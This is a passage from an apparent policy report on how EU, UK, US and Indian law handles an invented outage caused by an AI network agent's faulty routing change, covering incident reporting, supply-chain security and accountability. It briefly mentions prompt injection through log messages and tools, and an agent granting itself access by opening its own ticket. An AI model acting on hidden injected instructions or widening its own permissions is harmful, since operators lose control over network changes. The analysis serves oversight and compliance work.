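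The hypothetical operator has 2 million cloud users in the EU, so its reporting threshold is 100,000 users. The faulty change cut off 140,000 users, or 7%, for 75 minutes, so the operator must report the outage. The 1 million figure applies only to services with more than 20 million users.

The percentage applies to each cloud service separately. If the 140,000 people were all the users of a distinct product, such as a hosted database, that product was completely unavailable and the 30-minute limit applies instead. The count includes people who use the service through a business customer. An operator that can't calculate the number must use its estimate of the maximum possible number.

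An incident at any of these companies is also significant if it causes, or could cause, a death, considerable damage to someone's health, or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Losses include overtime, compensation, contractual penalties and lost revenue, but not fines or insurance premiums. Refunding 140,000 users about €3.57 each would cost €500,000, so fairly modest refunds could make an outage reportable on their own.

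The regulation exempts scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance. An operator could hardly use this exemption for the 02:10 change, even if it had given the agent a nightly maintenance window, because nobody planned for the customers to lose service.

### A faster reversal, or a second fault

If the agent detects the problem and reverses its change after 50 minutes, the outage still affects 7% of cloud users but lasts less than an hour, so it falls below the threshold for partial outages. The operator would have to report it only if it met another criterion, such as the one for financial loss.

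The operator arguably must report the shorter outage anyway. A cloud incident of any duration is also significant if it compromises the integrity of data "related to the provision of" the service and affects more than 5% of users. A wrong routing cost is arguably such data. The parallel rule for domain name providers supports this reading, since it exempts cases where a small number of domain names have incorrect data "because of misconfiguration". That exemption would be unnecessary if misconfigured data never counted as compromised. However, this reading would make the one-hour limit almost meaningless for outages that begin with a configuration error, which the Commission probably did not intend. Reporting the outage would still be the safer choice for the operator.

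Suppose the agent makes the same mistake twice in six months and causes a 50-minute outage each time. Under Article 4 of the regulation, the two outages count together as one significant incident only if they have the same apparent root cause and their combined cost exceeds the financial threshold. Their durations are not added together. For a company with a turnover above €10 million, the two outages would be reportable if they cost €300,000 each, but not if they cost €200,000 each.

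The root-cause condition is difficult to apply to a language model. If the agent misreads an optical fault in March and a congestion alarm in June, and sends a wrong routing command both times, an operator could attribute both incidents to the same unreliable model or treat them as two unrelated misdiagnoses. The Commission included recurring incidents because they can indicate serious weaknesses in risk management, which favours attributing both to the model. But the operator makes the initial judgement and has an obvious interest in treating them as unrelated.

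### The mobile network follows national rules

None of these numbers applies to the 20,000 people who could not make calls. Article 23 allows the Commission to set thresholds for telecom operators, but the 2024 regulation sets none for them. Any figures must come from national law, and where there are none, the operator must decide whether 75 minutes without voice calls is a "severe" disruption or does "considerable" damage. The loss of emergency calls would be a good reason to report, and so would the fact that the operator must already explain the same change in its report on the cloud service.

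The two reports may go to different countries. Under NIS2, a cloud provider is regulated by the member state where it has its main establishment, while a telecom operator is regulated by each state where it provides services. A group that runs a shared transport network for mobile subsidiaries in four countries could therefore have to check an outage caused by one agent command against four sets of telecom reporting thresholds.

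British law is similarly open-ended for telecoms. Under the Communications Act 2003, a provider must inform Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable of a security compromise that significantly affects its network or service. Whether the effect is significant depends on factors including how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how large an area it covered. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 give cloud providers 72 hours to report. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an initial notification within 24 hours, bringing Britain closer to NIS2.

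### American user-minutes and India's six hours

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires a mobile carrier to report a voice outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. For example, a carrier would have to report a 75-minute outage affecting 20,000 users, because 20,000 multiplied by 75 is 1.5 million user-minutes. The carrier has two hours from discovering the outage to send a first notification, 72 hours to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final one.

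If an agent's change causes an outage for 20,000 users, the carrier must report it once it has lasted 45 minutes. If the agent reverses the change after 50 minutes, the total is 1 million user-minutes, and the carrier must still report the outage. The American formula multiplies users by minutes, so a shorter outage can be reportable if it affects more users. In the EU, a partial cloud outage is reportable only if it lasts more than an hour, however many users it affects.

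The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would apply to more sectors. It would require a report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, but only once the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Even under a final rule, the 02:10 change would probably not have to be reported, because the Act concerns events that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority", and the agent was using permissions the operator had given it.

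India sets a much shorter deadline of six hours, both in its 2024 telecom cyber security rules and in separate rules for critical telecom infrastructure. The duty covers "security incidents", meaning events with a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, interpret this as excluding faults in automation that pose no security risk. They accept that India's older, more general cyber incident rules are broad enough to cover a complete network outage caused by AI. If an agent only slowed down a region's network, the incident would fall outside both the telecom rules and the general ones.

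### What the agent vendor and the model provider must report

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires the vendor of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

This two-day deadline will rarely apply to a network agent. Most such agents fall outside the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the deadline has little practical effect before December 2027 because the high-risk duties have been postponed. The disruption must also be irreversible. The operator reversed the 02:10 change in 75 minutes, and most routing faults are reversed too. An agent that destroyed a domain registry's records and their backups might cause irreversible disruption, but its vendor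 would have to report it only if the agent was also high-risk.

Model providers come under Article 55, which applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Nannini and colleagues explain, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or ones that the Commission designates. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance, adds deadlines, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The two-day deadline would not apply to the 02:10 outage, and the five-day deadline could apply only if someone had compromised the model.

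The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect an agent vendor today. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that most AI agents fall within the Act's scope because it covers standalone software with a network connection. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

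The agent's own mistake is hard to fit under either heading, because nobody exploited a weakness and the product's defences worked as designed. If an attacker had caused the same change by hiding an instruction in a log message, the vendor might well have to report it. The vendor's duty can therefore depend on whether an attacker was involved, which the vendor could learn only from the operator's logs.

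### Several clocks for one change

Other reporting duties can begin on the same night. If a bank uses the cloud service and classifies the outage as major, DORA requires the bank to report it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), temporary loss of access to personal data can count as a data breach, so customers who keep personal data in the cloud may also have to assess the outage. The table shows the duties that the 02:10 change could trigger in the EU.

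| Who reports | Law | Does the duty apply? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, for the cloud service | NIS2 | Yes | 24 hours after awareness |
| Operator, for the mobile network | NIS2 and national law | Depends on the country | 24 hours after awareness |
| Bank that uses the cloud service | DORA | If the bank classifies the outage as major | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after awareness |
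| Customer that stores personal data | GDPR | If the loss of access puts people's rights at risk | 72 hours after awareness |
| Agent vendor | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably only if someone attacked the agent | 24 hours after awareness |
| Model provider | AI Act, Article 55 | Almost certainly not | Without undue delay; 2 days under the Code for irreversible disruption |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and two other regimes among those affected, and describes the principle as "report once, share many". The operator would still have to apply each law's test for whether an outage must be reported.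 Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the triggers, contents and deadlines of NIS2 reports would stay the same, and that the portal would forward each report to the right national body.

*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the portal but calls for it to cover AI Act reports as well, which the Commission's plan left out. Several governments rejected an EU portal run by ENISA because of its complexity and the possible risks to information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The article also describes a compromise, supported by more than a dozen states, including Germany, France and Spain, under which ENISA would set up an information point. CENTR, the association of Europe's national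 domain registries, opposes the EU portal and prefers national ones, but complains that governments were reducing those to information points too.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not settled its own. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, has paused the talks there. For now, an operator has to send each report separately.

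### What regulators cannot learn from these reports

Regulators cannot tell from NIS2 reports how many outages AI agents have caused. Article 23 requires the final report to include a root cause, but the operator does not have to state whether a person, a script or an agent made the change that caused the outage. An operator could truthfully report "incorrect routing configuration" in all three cases. National authorities send ENISA anonymised, aggregated summaries every three months, but these cannot include details missing from the original reports.

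Incident reports under NIS2 are becoming more uniform. Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting* dates the adoption of EU-wide templates to 26 May 2026. A template could easily include a question about AI, though the directive itself does not require operators to answer one.

Regulators also hear about few near misses. If an engineer at the approval gate rejects a dangerous change the agent proposed, or an automatic rollback undoes it within two minutes, the operator has no duty to tell anyone. Article 30 of NIS2 lets companies report near misses voluntarily without taking on extra obligations, but an operator gains little from reporting that its agent nearly cut off 140,000 people. Regulators therefore lose a lot of useful information, because near misses would probably be much more common than outages and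 would reveal the same errors with less harm.

The model provider may never hear about the failure. NIS2 requires the operator to inform the authorities and, where appropriate, its customers, but not the model provider. The AI Act requires operators to report serious incidents to the vendor only if the system is high-risk. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and to give users a way to report them. A provider that hosts the model can see the agent's requests, but these rarely show that a city lost its phone service an hour later. Unless a contract requires the operator to report the failure, the provider may not know to correct the fault or warn other operators that use the same model.

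### A duty to report AI incidents in telecoms

Agarwal, of India's Department of Telecommunications, and Nene, of the country's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, propose closing these gaps through telecom law. They would add a category called "telecommunications AI incident" to the rules under India's Telecommunications Act 2023. It would cover any event in which the use of AI in a network leads, directly or indirectly and with or without malice, to disrupted or degraded service; unauthorised access to network resources or data; bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes; or harm to people, property or the environment.

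An agent could easily cause several of the incidents that Agarwal and Nene describe. An AI system might introduce a configuration error that worsens service without compromising security, schedule a reboot at the busiest time of day, or restore the wrong customers first after an outage. India's telecom security rules would not cover most of these. Agarwal and Nene also consider the AI Act's "serious and irreversible" test too demanding for telecoms, because it excludes smaller failures that gradually reduce a network's reliability.

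Reporting would be compulsory for high-risk incidents and voluntary for the rest. An existing body, such as the telecom regulator, would keep a confidential database with standard entries for root cause, severity and the network function affected. Companies that reported in good faith could receive some protection from liability. The proposal also includes regular risk assessments and AI tests in the certification of telecom equipment, and suggests first trying the reporting scheme in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules.

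Agarwal and Nene consider the existing public databases of AI incidents a poor substitute. The databases depend on volunteers and news stories, so they mostly record failures that the public can see, such as those on social media. A misrouted transport network would appear in them only if somebody outside the company learned that AI was responsible. The problem extends beyond India. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the laws of ten countries and found that telecom rules in particular took little account of AI.

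One objection is that operators, who already have several reports to write in the first three days, would have to write another. Agarwal and Nene themselves list limited staff, competing priorities and a lack of people trained to assess AI failures among the barriers to reporting. They also expect operators in competitive markets to resist because they fear for their reputations. Their definition adds to the burden, because language models produce varying answers by design and "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes" could therefore describe normal operation. Requiring reports only for high-risk incidents would help, but they leave regulators to decide which incidents those are.

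It is also difficult to determine whether the AI caused an outage. In the invented case, the agent may have chosen the wrong router because of an error in the model's reasoning, an old router name in the inventory, or an ambiguous instruction from an engineer. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that the opacity of AI models makes finding the root cause exceptionally difficult. A company asked to declare an "AI incident" would have a strong incentive to blame the inventory instead of the model.

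A regulator could avoid much of this argument by asking what happened before asking why. An operator with good logs can establish within a day whether an agent issued the command, whether a person approved it and which version of the model was running. If the NIS2 templates asked for these facts, filling them in would take a few minutes and would not require the operator to admit that the AI was at fault. The reports would still leave out near misses and outages below the thresholds. The case for Agarwal and Nene's broader scheme is stronger for those incidents, but it rests on an analogy with aviation and other industries that learn from incident reports. Agarwal and Nene concede that there is little data on AI failures in Indian telecoms, and recommend pilot schemes to find out whether the reporting would work.

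## Supply-chain security when the model belongs to another company

To find out which version of the model was running at 02:10, the operator may need help from a company with which it has no contract. Suppose it bought the agent from a vendor that rents a language model from a model provider, which runs it in a fourth company's cloud. The agent's requests and the model's answers travel along this chain. The further a company is from the operator's own network, the less the operator can usually inspect.

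| Link in the chain | What the operator can usually inspect | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data the agent reads | Logs, inventory records, permissions and the commands the agent issued | Whether a given piece of text will mislead the model |
| Agent vendor | Contract, product documents, audit reports | Source code, failures at other customers |
| Model provider | Published documents, version name, terms of use | Training data, unpublished test results, changes to the software around the model |
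| Cloud host | Security certificates, the region where the servers stand | Staff access, the host's own suppliers |

An agent's tools can bring in more suppliers. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software and data, and another company may run the software they connect to. Ameur and colleagues note that earlier surveys of such protocols examined weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A compromised tool can therefore affect the agent's decisions without access to the routers.

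Information about risks does not reliably reach every company in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's developer knows its failure modes but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use it but may never learn of its failure modes. Companies keep some of this knowledge confidential. Other risks appear only when separate parts interact, as when a sound model receives an out-of-date router name from a sound inventory tool.

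### How far NIS2 reaches

Article 21(2)(d) of NIS2 requires the operator's security measures to cover its relationships with its "direct suppliers or service providers". Under Article 21(3), the operator must consider each direct supplier's specific vulnerabilities, product quality and security practices, including how it develops software. The agent vendor is a direct supplier, but the model provider is not, because it is two contracts away. Recital 85 adds only that operators "could consider" risks from other levels of the chain.

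The model still matters for compliance, because an agent's quality depends heavily on it and Article 21's general duty covers risks from any source. An operator that never asked which model the agent runs on could hardly claim to have assessed the product. The best reading is probably that the operator must manage the risk the model creates but has no duty to contract with the model provider or audit that company. Without some limit of this kind, every operator would have to vet the companies that make its suppliers' chips.

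An operator's duties towards the model's developer depend on who signs the contract with that developer. Deutsche Telekom built its RAN Guardian agent itself with a Google model, so if it rents that model directly, Google is a direct supplier. An operator that buys a finished agent containing the same model has weaker duties towards Google, although the model may make the same mistakes.

DLA Piper's *NIS2 directive explained part 3 supply chain security* (2025) points out that the directive gives little guidance on securing a supply chain and that the Commission's implementing regulation supplies the detail. In the invented case, that regulation applies only to the cloud service. When choosing suppliers, the cloud operator must consider whether it can diversify and avoid lock-in. Its contracts must also specify, "where appropriate", terms including prompt notice of security incidents, a right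 to audit or to receive audit reports, and security requirements for subcontractors.

The subcontracting term comes closest to covering the model provider. But a vendor might argue that it buys access to a model as it would any other component, and that this isn't subcontracting. The vendor also cannot pass on an audit right that the model provider never gave it. The operator must also keep a register of suppliers, but only direct ones, so a supervisor could see the agent's name in it without learning which model the agent uses. The operator could voluntarily add the model, its version and its host.

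Article 22 of the NIS2 Directive lets the EU examine supply chains that no single operator can inspect. The NIS Cooperation Group, made up of national authorities, the Commission and ENISA, may assess the risks of a critical supply chain for the whole EU, and operators must then take the results into account. The criteria for choosing a chain include how much operators rely on it, whether alternatives exist and, for emerging services, how important they may become. Language models that control networks would meet at least the last criterion.

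The EU does not appear to have assessed the supply-chain risks of language models. The European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* announced two assessments in February 2026, one of connected vehicles and the other of detection equipment. The vehicle assessment identified 107 risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *NIS Cooperation Group adopted risk assessment concerning connected and automated vehicles*. The accompanying guidance, the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), is non-binding and deliberately avoids singling out technologies. Its scenarios include a faulty update to a widely used system, supplier lock-in, and geopolitical tension affecting a foreign supplier. All three could happen with a hosted model.

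### What DORA and the British rules add

DORA applies to any banks among the operator's cloud customers, and in that relationship the operator is the supplier. Article 28 requires a bank to keep a register of its technology contracts and, for services that support a critical or important function, a documented and tested exit plan. Under Article 29, the bank must consider before signing whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. The contract terms that Article 30 requires for critical or important functions include rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

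DORA also covers more of the supply chain than NIS2 does. Recital 5 of Regulation 2024/1773, in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends a bank's contract policy to subcontractors whose services support critical or important functions or material parts of them. Whether that includes the agent's suppliers depends on what kind of failure the bank considers. A bank that considers only the loss of a supplier will overlook the risk of the model making a mistake. If the model provider went offline, engineers could run the cloud by hand and the bank might notice nothing. But the model was online at 02:10, and its mistake could have stopped the bank's service for 75 minutes.

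Britain's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 are the most useful of these rules for the mobile network. A network provider must identify and reduce the risks that arise when its suppliers contract with other companies, including the company that supplies the model. Its contracts must require suppliers to disclose risks and to let the provider monitor what they do on its network. It must also have a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier's service stops.

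| | NIS2 implementing regulation | DORA | British telecom regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operator, for its cloud service | Bank that uses the cloud service | Operator, for its mobile network |
| Inspection | Right to audit or receive audit reports, where appropriate | Access, inspection and audit for critical or important functions | Ability to monitor the supplier's activity on the network |
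| Companies behind the supplier | Security requirements for subcontractors | Assessment of subcontracting chains | Risks from suppliers' own contracts |
| End of supply | Return and disposal of information | Tested exit plan and transition period | Written plan to keep the network running |

The British code of practice has separate guidance for "third party administrators", outside companies that manage a provider's network. A vendor that runs the agent as a service would probably count as one. Under the code, privileged access, meaning the power to change important systems, should be temporary and tied to a ticket for a specific purpose, and administrators should not be able to grant it to themselves. Permanent write access for an agent clearly departs from these rules. If an agent can open its own ticket and automatically receive access, it follows the procedure but is no longer restrained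 by it.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers the model

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will put most of its duties on the vendor. The Act lists network management systems as "important products" of class I. Vendors can assess class I products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme, and otherwise need an outside assessor. Class II products, which include firewalls, always require an outside assessment. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards body ETSI is writing seventeen product-specific standards under the Act.

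An agent belongs in class I if managing a network is its core function. The repair agent in the invented case probably qualifies, since it monitors and reconfigures routers. A general-purpose agent that an operator connects to its routers probably doesn't, even if it does the same work. An agent that the operator writes for its own use may not be covered by the Act at all, because the Act applies to products that a company places on the market.

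For a hosted model, the definition of "remote data processing" matters more than the class. Processing on a remote server counts as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. The first condition is easy to meet because the agent can't choose a repair without its model. The manufacturer meets the second if it trained the model itself. If it rents a general-purpose model that another company designed, the model is probably outside the product.

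The vendor must still assess the risks of the whole product and exercise due diligence over components from other companies. It is unclear whether a model that the agent reaches over the internet counts as a component. If it does not, the Act could cover the code that sends the router's logs to the model but not the model itself, even if the model chooses the wrong router.

### A change that the operator did not make

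When a provider replaces a hosted model, the operator's earlier tests no longer apply. The implementing regulation's change management rules require operators to test changes before making them, based on their risk assessment, but the rules are written for operators who control when a change happens.

The regulation partly deals with this by requiring operators to analyse the risks of changes to their suppliers' products and services. But the contract terms it lists (EUR-Lex) include notice of incidents and not notice of changes, so an operator could adopt every listed term and still not learn that the model had changed. It would have to negotiate for a fixed model version, advance notice of its withdrawal and time to test the replacement alongside it. Providers commonly offer fixed versions but eventually retire them. They may also alter the filters or other software around an unchanged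 model, so the operator should regularly replay a set of old faults and compare the answers.

An agent can change even if its model doesn't. Nannini and colleagues call gradual shifts in an agent's behaviour "runtime behavioral drift". If the repair agent keeps notes on earlier faults, one mistaken note might affect its diagnoses for months. The paper concludes that high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Most network agents aren't classed as high-risk, but their operators still need to know whether last month's tests apply to the agent running today. Saving the agent's notes and instructions along with the model's version would help them check.

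### Parts lists and learned behaviour

Security teams increasingly rely on a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program and their versions. If researchers find a flaw in version 2.3 of a library, an operator can search its lists and patch the affected systems. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up this list but not to publish it. The NIS2 implementing regulation requires cloud operators to have processes for obtaining information about the components of critical products they buy.

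This works much less well for a language model. A list can give the model's name and version, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the provider set during training. No entry would show that the model confuses two similar router names or relies too heavily on old inventory records. If the operator discovers such a weakness, there may be no single component to patch. Extended formats can usefully record training data and test results, but a general test score gives little indication of how the model will perform on one company's network.

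The AI Act fills part of the gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models, since August 2025, to document a model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. Only the vendor is entitled to this documentation, so the operator should ask for it in the contract. The operator can also set its own limits on the agent's behaviour, such as never changing a router other than the one named in the alarm, and check the delivered product against them. The implementing regulation already requires methods for validating critical products against stated security requirements, and an operator could reasonably include such limits in those requirements.

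### Network data on another company's servers

To diagnose the failing link, the agent sends out router names, addresses and configuration. Together these describe how the network is built and which traffic it blocks, which would be valuable to an attacker. Logs may also contain passwords or data about subscribers. Recital 88 of NIS2 calls for appropriate security measures when operators rely on outside companies for data analysis, and the British regulations require providers to manage data sharing with suppliers securely.

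A contract can limit how long the model provider keeps the data, forbid training on it and name the region where it is processed. But the operator can rarely verify deletion, and a provider may have to obey its home country's laws wherever its servers are. NIS2 reflects this legal risk in its criteria for EU assessments, which put particular emphasis on services subject to requirements from non-EU countries.

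The operator can also replace real names and addresses with placeholders before sending data to the model. This reduces what an outsider could learn, but the operator's software must then match each placeholder in the model's answer to the right router. A mistake in that step could change the wrong router, just as a mistake by the model could.

### Running the model locally

Some companies publish open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own servers. A local model changes only when the operator changes it, and the operator's data stays in-house. If a wrong routing change cuts an agent off from a hosted model, the agent can't use that model to work out how to reverse the change, but it could still reach a local copy on a separate management network.

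Local hosting also simplifies the legal position. If the vendor ships the model with the agent, the model is much more clearly a component of the product, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor to exercise due diligence over it. In Britain, a local model would make it easier to meet the rule that a provider must be able to run its network without relying on equipment abroad.

But the operator takes on work that the model provider used to do. It needs specialised chips, staff who can run them, and a plan for replacing the model as it ages. It may also have to accept a less capable model than the provider's. The operator still can't tell how the model will behave by inspecting its files, so any hidden weakness in a downloaded model ends up in the operator's own systems.

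The case for local hosting is strongest for agents that can change routing or other systems that everything else depends on. For an agent that only reads logs and advises engineers, a hosted model carries less operational risk, although the operator still has to protect the data. An operator could also use a hosted model for difficult diagnoses and a smaller local one for the few changes it allows the agent to make.

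### High-risk suppliers in the revised Cybersecurity Act

A government can also make a supplier unavailable. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the EU Cybersecurity Act to include rules on "high-risk suppliers", a category unrelated to the AI Act's high-risk systems. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain* describes a five-step mechanism that begins with an EU-level risk assessment, which the Commission or at least three member states could request. The NIS Cooperation Group would have six months to complete it.

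The criteria for identifying a high-risk supplier would include non-technical ones. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) advises companies to expect legal and contractual risk if their suppliers operate in countries that the Commission considers high-risk. Affected mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within 36 months. National governments want a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (September 2026) reports that the European Parliament would shorten the 36 months to two years.

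*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 3 December that governments had also dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Many observers had expected the EU to use this power against China. Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, so operators have no duties under it.

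The debate has mostly concerned telecom equipment, and it is uncertain how the rules would apply to a language model. They could particularly affect local hosting, because several popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and keeping a model's files on a European server protects the data but does not change who trained the model.

### When the Pentagon excluded a model provider

The United States has already excluded an American model provider, Anthropic, from part of its market. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The dispute began when Anthropic refused to authorise Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

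On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Formal notice followed on 4 March and took effect immediately, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The government had initially gone further, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and defence contractors to stop all business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

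Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the designation before her was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

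The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The statute covers actions that sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority required no hostile motive, so a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions could count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had deceptive, subversive acts in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling treats ordinary licence terms as security threats.

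But some of the majority's concern is practical. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. A network operator should also check whether a provider's terms or safeguards could block a repair, for example if the model misclassifies a security fix as an attack. This risk is a reason to test the model and negotiate the terms, which the operator can do without treating the provider as a saboteur.

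Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the Washington designation stands. The California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the case.

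Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. NIS2 does not give ministers the power to exclude a supplier because of its terms of use. A European operator could still lose access to a model if the provider's home government restricted exports or the provider withdrew from the market.

The American case shows how quickly a supplier can become unavailable, although it did not concern telecom networks. The formal notice came five days after Hegseth's public order. A carrier that sold services to the department might have had to check whether any of its agents, including those bought from other companies, ran on Claude. Anthropic told the court that the department required continued supply for up to six months, which suggests that even a determined customer could not replace the model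 immediately.

A local copy of the model would keep running if the provider cut off access, but a legal ban on using the model would apply to the copy too. Switching to another provider's model may take only a few lines of code, but the operator would have to repeat its tests, because the new model could respond differently to the same alarm. Until the tests were finished, the operator would have to run the network with scripts and engineers.

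## Who is accountable for an action that no person chose

In the invented case, nobody at the operator, the agent vendor or the company whose model the agent was running on at 02:10 chose the faulty routing change. Someone still has to explain the outage to the regulator, and someone has to bear its cost. It also matters who could have prevented the outage, because that may be a different company. Here the operator answers to the regulator, and the customers probably absorb most of their own losses. The knowledge needed to foresee the mistake was split between several companies.

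### The operator and its board answer to the regulator

NIS2 makes a company's "management bodies", usually its board, responsible for cybersecurity. Under Article 20, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 20 Governance*, they must approve the measures the company takes under Article 21, oversee how staff carry them out, and undergo training. National law must also make it possible to hold them liable if the company infringes Article 21. An agent that can change live routing alters the company's risks enough that the board should probably approve the limits on it, though the board doesn't have to approve each routing change. A director who didn't know about the agent until after an outage would struggle to show any oversight.

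Addleshaw Goddard points out that the form of that director's liability depends on national law. For "essential entities", the more strictly supervised of the directive's two classes, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managerial work, but only after the company has missed a deadline for fixing its failings.

The company itself faces larger sums. RGPD's *General conditions for imposing administrative fines on essential and important entities* reproduces Article 34, which requires the maximum fine for an essential entity to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the other class, "important entities", the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. The operator in the invented case is almost certainly essential. If its group had a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would be at least €60 million, and national law could set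 it higher. These fines are for breaches of Articles 21 and 23, so the outage alone would not lead to one.

A British case gives some idea of how a regulator treats a technical fault that nobody intended. On 25 June 2023, a configuration error in a file on a BT server disrupted the UK's system for connecting emergency calls. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) reports that BT's staff could not find the cause and tried to switch to a backup platform, but the instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure. Their failed attempt turned a partial disruption into a total outage. The second attempt worked, but the backup platform could not cope with demand. Over ten and a half hours, nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, reduced by 30% from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled.

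Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) found BT in breach because it was unprepared. BT lacked tested procedures for identifying and dealing with such a failure, and it lacked an adequate backup system. Both findings would stand if an AI agent had written the faulty file. The case therefore supports holding an operator responsible whatever the technical cause, but it does not make the operator liable for every fault. Ofcom did not decide that the configuration error was itself a breach, and because BT settled, no tribunal tested Ofcom's reasoning. The operator in the invented case might avoid a fine if it had restored service in 75 minutes because it had rehearsed its recovery.

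### "The AI did it" as a defence

Data protection authorities have already rejected the defence that no person chose the action. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took the same view of Clearview AI, a company whose software had collected more than three billion facial images. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations that they remain fully accountable for the security and data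 protection risks of highly autonomous agents they deploy.

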